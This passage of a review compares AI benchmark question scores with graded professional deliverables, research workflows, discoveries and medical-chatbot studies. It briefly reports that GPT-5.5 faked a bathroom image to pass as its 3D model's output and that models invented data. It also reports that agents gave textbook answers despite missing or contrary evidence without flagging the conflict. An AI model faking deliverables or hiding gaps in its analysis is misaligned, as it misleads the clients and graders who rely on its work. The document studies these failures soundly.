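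Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI made the test and a competitor made Claude, so bias towards OpenAI's own models cannot explain Claude's lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and its older GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a combined win and tie rate of 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each win or tie 57% of the time, so the graders clearly preferred the model's work. This is strong evidence that models can do some kinds of professional work, at least when the request is complete.

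An employer can also use a win rate to decide whether to delegate work to a model. Experts needed 109 minutes on average to check a deliverable that would take 404 minutes to produce. If they redo every deliverable that loses, delegating saves time only when the model's win rate is above 109/404, or about 27%. GPT-4o would therefore have slowed them down, while GPT-5 would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. A GPQA score cannot be used this way because it does not measure how often someone would have to redo the work.

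### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and music, and all but ten are private. Most are past jobs by freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The freelancers received an average of $41 for providing a sample of their old work. The projects had taken an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less.

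Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the model's deliverable as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

In the same season, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia projects because evaluators must be able to judge the results by eye or ear. "Professional competence" covers both kinds of work, so no single question-answering score could have predicted both results. Anyone who claims that a score predicts competence needs to specify the kind of work.

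Results then improved quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score has a margin of error of about six points by the formula used for GPQA, so its 20-point lead is real. The difference between the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra amounts to one project.

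The testers also gave later models better working conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. When Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software, so those two changes explain little of the later rise.

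The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. However, nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The 94.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well people can recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the deliverables improved, and they checked every deliverable that evaluators had passed.

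### AA-Briefcase and GDPx

In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis wrote and runs, models must find the relevant information themselves. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks in four business projects, each simulating several weeks of work. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey designed them. The projects come with nearly 2,000 source files, including thousands of emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. The grade combines a rubric with comparisons between models' deliverables on quality of analysis and presentation.

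Claude Fable 5 ranked first at the launch in June 2026 but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Closed questions never test the use of multiple files, and models met a requirement less often the more files it depended on. Stronger models met about 55% of the requirements that needed only the request itself and about 40% of those that needed five or more other files.

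SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a newsletter on AI and computer chips, launched the GDPx test in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) worked with 14 data companies on its tasks, which cover 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from official lists of occupations, as GDPval and another test, Agents' Last Exam, do.

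The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Like early HLE scores, these scores are low partly because the makers wanted tasks that the leading models would usually fail. Some models also lost points because their safety systems blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

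### The same models on questions and on deliverables

The table below shows results from October to early December 2026. Artificial Analysis measured the HLE-Diamond scores without tools. The HLE scores with tools, the Remote Labor Index results and GPT-6 Astra's AA-Briefcase rating come from Anthropic's page. The other ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* and its page for GDPval-AA, its own version of GDPval. AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA both use Elo ratings. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

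| Model | HLE-Diamond | HLE with tools | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | 41.3% | 1781 | 1830 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 67.7% | 21.3% | 1796 | 1866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 57.2% | 20.8% | 1569 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 65.6% | 17.9% | 1669 | 1767 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | – | – | 1672 | 1856 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the most striking case. On HLE-Diamond it is 31 points behind Opus 5.5 and 23 points behind Fable 5.1, yet its GDPval-AA rating is too close to Opus 5.5's to separate them, and it is level with Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase. GDPval's 220 graded tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones, but this is less likely to explain the AA-Briefcase result because those tasks are private. An employer who rejected Kimi because of its HLE-Diamond score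 would have missed a model that does office work about as well as some much better-known ones.

GPT-6 Astra shows the opposite pattern. It beats Fable 5.1 on HLE-Diamond but trails it by 100 points on AA-Briefcase. In *DAYJOB*, Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested models on tax work. GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of attempts and Opus 5.5 passed 9.2%, although the two models are only four points apart on HLE-Diamond.

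The top-ranked model also differs between the two tests. In October, Opus 5.5 led HLE-Diamond, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-range model, led AA-Briefcase. By December, Sonnet 5.5 led Opus 5.5 by 15 points on AA-Briefcase, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons, and their margins of error overlapped. Sonnet 5.5 also came first on Surge AI's tax test, with 10.8%. It is probably at least as good as Opus 5.5 at this kind of office work.

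The two question columns also rank the models differently. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on HLE-Diamond but eight points behind it on HLE with tools. Some of the mismatch between questions and deliverables may therefore come from differences between individual tests rather than between kinds of task.

### Correlations across many models

Four or five models are too few to measure a correlation, but larger studies have compared many tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* covers 17 tests, any two of which have at least five models in common. It uses rank correlations, which compare how two tests order the models. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared eight tests and found that all 28 pairs correlated positively.

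These correlations are weaker evidence for question scores than they seem, although they are much higher than the correlation of 0.40 between people's job knowledge and job performance. They cover tests of all kinds rather than comparing question sets with graded deliverables in particular. They also include models from different years, which raises the correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns.

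The effect can be large. If the release date correlates at *d* with the scores on both tests, and the tests correlate at *r* with each other, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of the date is

(*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

With *r* = 0.73, this gives 0.25 if *d* = 0.8 and 0.47 if *d* = 0.7. These values of *d* are assumptions, but they show that a correlation of 0.73 across several years is compatible with a fairly weak one among the models a buyer could choose between today.

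The figures for the Remote Labor Index have the same problem. Seven models from 2026 have both an automation rate and an HLE score with tools: GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and five of Anthropic's models. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.79, although with seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.97. Anthropic's five models rank in the same order on both tests, but that is also roughly their release order, so a buyer could have ranked them about as well from the release dates alone. GPT-6 Astra is the exception to this correlation, with the second-lowest HLE score of the seven but the third-highest automation rate.

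The HLE scores are also a poor guide to how much better one model is than another. Fable 5.2 scores 6.5 points higher than Opus 5.5 on HLE and has nearly double the automation rate. Fable 5 scores about six points higher than Opus 4.8 on HLE (63.8% versus 57.9%) and also has nearly double the automation rate, but the rates are lower, at 15.8% and 8.3%. No one could have told from the HLE scores alone whether a model would complete a twelfth of the projects or two-fifths of them.

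Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension, general capability, dominates benchmark scores. It calls the largest remaining difference "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests that a developer's training choices give its models a recognisable pattern of scores. The table loosely fits this, since Anthropic's models score higher than GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase, even one that scores lower on HLE-Diamond.

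Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single index of capability. Its *Included benchmarks* lists GDPval among the index's 59 benchmarks, alongside GPQA Diamond and HLE. Any correlation between the index and results on GDPval's deliverables is therefore partly due to GDPval being included in the index.

### Why deliverables fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators reported in about 400 evaluations. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% included corrupted files and 15% were inconsistent; some had more than one fault. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

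Scores on closed questions could not have predicted most of these faults, because an answer of a few words or a number cannot be corrupted, cut short or inconsistent with a second file. Each HLE question requires one thing, whereas a client's brief may contain twenty requirements. On GDPval, failure to follow instructions was the most common reason that models from Anthropic, Google and xAI lost. Google's and xAI's models often failed to provide files they had promised.

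Factual errors, unlike the other failures, should be less common in models that know more. GDPval gives some support for this. GPT-5, which had led the HLE consortium's published results, was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors. It lost mainly because of formatting, and Claude Opus 4.1, which was better at layout, beat it overall. GPT-5's HLE score was a reasonable guide to its accuracy but not to its formatting, which decided the ranking. All the models sometimes invented data, an error that tests of abstention may predict.

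Some failures had little to do with ability. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. GPT-5 could evidently have checked its work without the prompt but usually did not. Most professionals learn this habit early, so there is no need to test it in an exam for humans.

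Models still differed in this habit in 2026. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 looked at images of its files 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. Artificial Analysis also found that weaker models fail by overlooking files or submitting nothing usable, while stronger ones more often fail by missing a requirement, sometimes one that appears only in a source file.

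GPT-5's deliverables were often usable even when graders preferred the professional's. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its deliverables unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for instance because they recommended fraud. In another 23% of cases, they preferred the model's version after all. Roughly half were usable but weaker than the professional's, and some clients would accept that to get a draft within minutes.

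### How good a criterion graded work is

Graded work measures professional competence much more closely than closed questions do, but still imperfectly. Disagreement among graders weakens any correlation, as it does with supervisors' ratings of employees, so some of the mismatch between question scores and GDPval results must come from the grading. Averaging nine comparisons per task removes part of this noise, but not the effect of tastes that graders share, such as a preference for attractive slides.

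The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who disliked AI could have marked such work down.

AI graders are cheaper than human graders but introduce other errors. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it matched human evaluators on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, whereas people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not show. Graders could detect this only by opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so AI grading is better for comparing models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

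GDPval-AA uses an AI judge, which in February 2026 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with human experts less often when it assessed OpenAI's stronger models, and other research has found that models tend to favour their own answers. Kimi's high GDPval-AA rating could partly reflect a bias in the judge towards its style.

Fully specified tasks probably overstate how well models would do at professional work. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified and said this matched the clarity they expect at work. But in an ordinary job, someone first has to obtain the information that makes a task clear. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also exclude work that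 involves talking to clients or colleagues. In AA-Briefcase, the model has to find requirements hidden among the files, but it cannot ask anyone to clarify them.

Other features make models look worse than they are. The Remote Labor Index compares every deliverable with one that a professional had already completed successfully, and nobody has measured how often a second freelancer would match that work. If a second freelancer matched it 70% of the time, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about 59% of the human rate. Brand and Burnham also doubt that the software let the models perform at their best, since popular design programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux computers that the agents used.

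The samples are also small. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four projects, and tasks from the same project share files, so they provide less evidence than 91 unrelated tasks would. GDPval's graded subset has five tasks per occupation, far too few to show that a model is ready to replace someone in that occupation.

Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful as they improve on these tests, but they do not think that even perfect scores would mean models could take over whole jobs. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend more of their time delegating and checking. In Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham similarly says that a model that does well on GPQA can be trusted with other self-contained, graduate-level science questions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski, however, would have predicted in 2020 that a model that answered half of GPQA's questions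 would have far larger effects on the economy. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a test.

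## Comparisons with research tasks and actual discoveries

Unlike most business reports and spreadsheets, research has to produce something nobody knew before. A tester could measure how much harder this is for models by changing only the task within the same scientific field. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did roughly this for OpenAI in *FrontierScience*, using two sets of new problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

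### Olympiad questions and research problems

The Olympiad set contains questions in the style of the international science competitions for school pupils. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches wrote them, and each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase. In one question, the task is to find where a light body could keep a fixed position relative to two much heavier bodies that orbit each other.

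For the Research set, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, contributed problems like those in their own work. Each problem should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades the answers with a 10-point rubric that gives credit for intermediate steps, and a score of at least seven counts as a success.

GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA and 77% on the 100 published Olympiad questions, but only 25% on the 60 published research problems. The older GPT-5 also scored 25% on the research problems, so two further releases brought no gain there. OpenAI concluded that models could already help with the parts of research that involve structured reasoning, but that their open-ended thinking still needed much improvement.

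The gap of 52 points probably exaggerates the difference between the tasks. A model that earned six points on every research problem would score zero. Some rubrics also award points for details that solvers must guess are relevant. In one chemistry problem, solvers must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a family of dyes. The rubric awards points for describing versions with 16 and 17 shared electrons, although the problem does not specify those numbers. A chemist could write a sound answer about other versions and still fail. Nobody has measured how well human scientists do on either set, so 25% might not be far below the score of a competent researcher from a neighbouring speciality.

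Models have since improved on olympiad questions. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested them on real competitions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89.5% in physics, 86.3% in chemistry and 95.1% in biology. The best models beat the human winner's score in physics and biology but fell well short of it in chemistry, where they did poorly on the hardest molecular structures.

### CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science

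Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected unpublished, research-level problems from physicists for *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. Each problem has a fixed final answer, so CritPt is still a set of closed questions, but solving one can take many steps of modelling and calculation. Scores on the original version remain low, with the highest on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page being 35.7%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

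Much of that apparent weakness comes from the test itself. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists, mostly at Yale University, work out their own solutions to 56 of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had a reported score of 32.3%. It scored 82.6% when graded against these solutions, and 87.5% after the physicists fixed unclear questions and dropped two. One problem required the energy of a magnetic system but didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the resulting answers differed by a factor of four.

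GPT-5.6 Sol also had tools in the later runs but not in the original one, which may account for some of its gain. But Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 17.7% to 54.6% without tools in either case. The original scores therefore did not prove that models were bad at physics.

A corrected version of CritPt, CritPt v2, has since come out. As of 27 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 72%, on the hard subset of 40 problems that Artificial Analysis uses.

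Terminal-Bench-Science tasks resemble closed questions even less. Terminal-Bench, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, asked scientists for workflows from their own research, such as using a season of satellite images to work out how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. The model works in a terminal, where it runs commands, writes programs and produces files. Each task has its own automatic tests, and the model gets credit only if it passes all of them. Scientists proposed 920 tasks, but only 70 reached the first release.

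In August 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 30.0% of the tasks. The table shows how later models did. Snorkel AI helps fund the test, and its *Terminal-Bench-Science* reports results for models running in their developers' own agent software, while Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same agent software.

| Model | HLE-Diamond | CritPt v2, hard subset | Terminal-Bench-Science (Artificial Analysis) | Terminal-Bench-Science (Snorkel AI) |
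|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 61% | 59% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 72% | 63% | 68.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | – | – | 40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 37% | 45% | 34% | – |

Reviewers chose tasks that were difficult for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rise since August partly reflects this selection. Still, two models now complete about three-fifths or more of these workflows without failing a check, which is much better evidence of useful research skill than a high score on HLE.

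HLE-Diamond gives a fair idea of how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with the leading models in science. Kimi is far behind them on all three tests, although it does office work about as well as they do. HLE-Diamond is a poor guide to how Fable 5.1 compares, because Fable is four points behind GPT-6 Astra on questions but 28 points behind on workflows. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra swap places on both research tests, but this may be chance, since the formula used for GPQA gives each score a margin of error of about 14 points on 40 problems and 11 points on 70 tasks.

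*FrontierMat* (2026), a test of difficult problems in materials research, shows a wider mismatch. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%, which was not significantly different from the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%). On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for scientific workflows, however, Opus 5.5 completes 63.3% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro completes 3.8% and GLM-5.3 completes 8.1%. The pattern is the same for workflows in the physical sciences alone. A laboratory that chose a model by its answers to materials problems could therefore choose one that rarely completes a research task.

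Terminal-Bench-Science also leaves out a large part of research. The task writer, like the writer of a closed question, has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as correct. The benchmark's stated goal is for agents to take over laborious technical work so that researchers can spend more time forming hypotheses and interpreting results.

### Whether an agent's answer follows the data

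In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether AI agents' conclusions depend on the evidence, as a researcher's conclusions should. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell of a sample.

For each question, Zhang and Li made altered copies of the data. In a control copy, they shuffled the cells and changed their labels, which should not affect the answer. In another, they removed the evidence, for instance by deleting the gene in question. In the last, they reversed the evidence, for instance by moving a gene's activity to a different type of cell, so that a different option became correct. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agents on every copy.

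Agents using three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said so in only 35% of runs, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data and then chose it as "the only option left". When the data supported a different answer, the agents gave that answer in 61% of runs and the original answer in 30%.

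Zhang and Li also calculated evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or reports the problem when the evidence is missing, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. By this measure, the Claude agents' accuracy falls from 95% to 41%. Opus 5.5 was right 98% of the time on the original data, but its evidence-grounded accuracy was 35%. The much weaker Haiku 4.5 scored 87% and 56%, although part of its lead in evidence-grounded accuracy came from changing its answer without saying that anything was missing.

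A correct answer on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that an agent analysed the data. The scoring makes the problem worse, because when the data are reversed, an agent that follows them loses the point and one that ignores them keeps it. The problem is partly due to the multiple-choice format, which forces an agent to pick an answer. When the evidence was missing, adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit Claude agents received for the original answer.

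The agents could analyse the data when they could not recall the answer. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the original gene names.

This is encouraging for research on subjects that nobody has written about, but less so for experiments that contradict the textbooks, where the data matter most. Keeping the textbook answer is not always a mistake, since a biologist who saw a familiar gene active in the wrong cells might reasonably suspect that someone had mixed up the files. But a good biologist would report the conflict, and most of the agents' runs that kept the original answer never mentioned one.

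### What single-turn tests leave out

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of scientific ability reward a correct prediction in a single turn, whereas an investigation lasts weeks or months and each result affects what to ask next. Its main example is the search for a solid material that can carry ions inside a battery. If a simulation predicts that a material will conduct ions well, a chemist first checks whether the simulation's assumptions inflated the result. If a sample then conducts badly, the chemist may learn that the simulation needs changing. A test that asks only for the material's conductivity does not measure the ability to check a prediction or to learn from a failed one.

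A study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records. When evidence refuted a belief, they revised it in only 26% of cases.

Bisht and colleagues also asked 12 models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models contained about 3.6, so consulting more models adds little variety. This does not show that models are less original than people, because ten specialists who had read the same paper might also propose many similar hypotheses.

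Their most ambitious claim is that larger models will not fix these problems, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of the laboratory. This is plausible but unproven. In the study they cite, the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding agent software for 1.5%. Better models may therefore help a lot, as they have on Terminal-Bench-Science, although that test does not measure whether an agent revises its beliefs.

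Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences. They do not dispute that models can make discoveries on their own in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.

### New results in mathematics, computing and biology

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős believed that as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI's public model at about that time, GPT-5.5, scored 41.4% on HLE without tools. Someone who took that score to mean that the model fails most expert questions would hardly have expected OpenAI to have a model that could settle an 80-year-old problem.

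The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved five months later. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Checking every combination of values takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that the time any method needs must grow exponentially with *n*. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

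On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the hypothesis, with a proof that a computer had checked step by step. Anthropic posted its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. People had formulated the hypothesis more than 20 years earlier. Researchers also posted simpler proofs within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

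Question-answering scores gave some reason to expect such a result. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose developers were the two companies that refuted the hypothesis, had both scored 78% on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions. But specialists already knew the answer to every question on that test, so no one could tell from a high score whether a model would overturn a claim that specialists had relied on for years.

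In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins through reasoning and code, although they were not built for biology. GPT-6.2 worked out the designs, and specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The designs still needed laboratory tests, which found evidence of binding for all five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a *Nature* report. This result is hard to judge without knowing how a protein designer with the usual software would do on the same targets.

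Question scores would have predicted this result poorly. HLE tests knowledge of facts that biologists have already established, and a model could answer many questions about proteins correctly and still design proteins that do not bind to anything.

High scores on test questions do not lead to discoveries equally easily in every field, and physics is an example. After correcting six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 90% on five of them. They then tested agents of the kind that had succeeded in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any. Ansari and colleagues also cite other work in which models derived new results in physics with expert guidance or outside checking.

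GPT-5.6 Sol still made some mistakes on the corrected questions. In one problem, it found the three numbers it needed but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. In others, it ignored a special case that the question allowed, or used a valid result where it did not apply. A proof checker would catch errors like these in mathematics, but in physics they could go unnoticed for a long time.

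Average scores also matter less when answers are easy to check. If each attempt at an open problem independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. A company can make that many attempts if a computer rejects the failures, but a laboratory that needs a month to test each idea cannot. A model with this success rate would score near zero on HLE, though it could be extremely valuable in mathematics.

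### Discoveries as a measure of research competence

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

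The medallists' objection resembles the usual complaint about exam scores, but applies to research problems. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas people develop while trying to solve it. If a model produces a long proof that nobody can learn from, mathematicians know the statement is true but may not be much better at proving the next one. Companies competing to solve famous problems first also have little reason to explain their solutions.

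The reply is that new results are the criterion that question sets are meant to predict. Once a model has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, nobody needs a question set to predict whether it can do such things. The result matters whether or not the model understood it, because every argument that relied on the hypothesis has lost that support. A human who had refuted it alone would be recognised as an outstanding researcher, and few people would ask for an exam score first. The simpler proofs that followed also suggest that an AI's result can help people understand a subject.

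The reply is convincing about problem-solving. Models can do original research in mathematics and theoretical computer science despite their mistakes on HLE. But the medallists are right that research includes more than solving problems. Erdős had already decided which question was worth asking about points in a plane, and computer scientists had already seen that the difficulty of 3-SAT mattered for hundreds of other problems. In that respect, a famous open problem is like a closed question whose answer nobody knows yet. Neither result shows whether a model could have come up with a question that would occupy mathematicians for 80 years. Most human researchers never do that either, so it would be an unreasonable standard for ordinary competence.

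Discoveries are also weak evidence of how often models succeed, because companies announce their successes. For example, the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, but an outsider cannot tell from it how many problems the model tried and failed to solve, or how much the attempts cost. This may not matter for advancing knowledge, since a proof is worth having however many failures came before it, but a university deciding whether to rely on a model for its everyday research needs to know the success rate.

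Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register their hypotheses in a public database before testing them. Companies could similarly publish a list of the open problems they intend to try, with the computing budget and human help planned for each. Failures would then be on record too, and researchers could check whether models with higher scores on expert-level questions solve more of the listed problems.

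## Clinical studies of models that pass medical exams

Researchers can check exam scores unusually directly in medicine, because they have tested the same models on exam questions, on simulated patients and with real people. Leading models now answer nearly every licensing-style question correctly, while a person needs about 60% to pass. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, accepts that AI has become very good at such questions but says that no patient ever came to him "with a nice summary" (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

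### Members of the public with a chatbot

An exam question gives the model a summary of the information it needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when an ordinary person has to supply that information instead. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults for a randomised study.

Participants read scenarios written by doctors and acted as the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

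Three groups each used a different chat model (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the model users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

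| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The second row shows that some information never reached the models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary details, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

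Participants also lost information between reading the models' replies and giving their final answers. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

In one case, two participants given a scenario describing bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed, so the model had some reason to answer differently, although Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency. Its mistake was to reassure the other participant without asking how the headache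 had started. A licensing question would normally state the sudden onset, so it would not test whether the model asks about it.

The researchers also checked directly whether exam scores predicted users' success. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in the scenarios from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and compared each model's score on them with its users' success rate. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of this gap. Some scenarios had as few as six matching questions, and all three models usually passed, so the narrow range of scores could have hidden a modest relationship.

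Using a model to play the patient did not reproduce the human participants' results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

The study is limited because its participants were not really ill. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more or less carefully than a volunteer earning £2.25. Another limit is that the scenarios covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well.

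The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. Newer models may be better at getting patients to mention details they have left out, and Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher exam scores would lead to better results with real users. Repeating the study with current models would be cheap, since payments to participants came to about £2,900. But the scenarios are now public, so a new study would need different ones to rule out that the models had seen them in training.

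### HealthBench and credit for asking

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, gives models credit for some of what the Oxford conversations lacked. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them between a model and a member of the public or a clinician, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, which adds points for what a good reply should do and deducts them for what it should not. Another model grades the reply using the rubric. Seeking context is one of the themes, so a model can earn points for asking a question that would change the advice.

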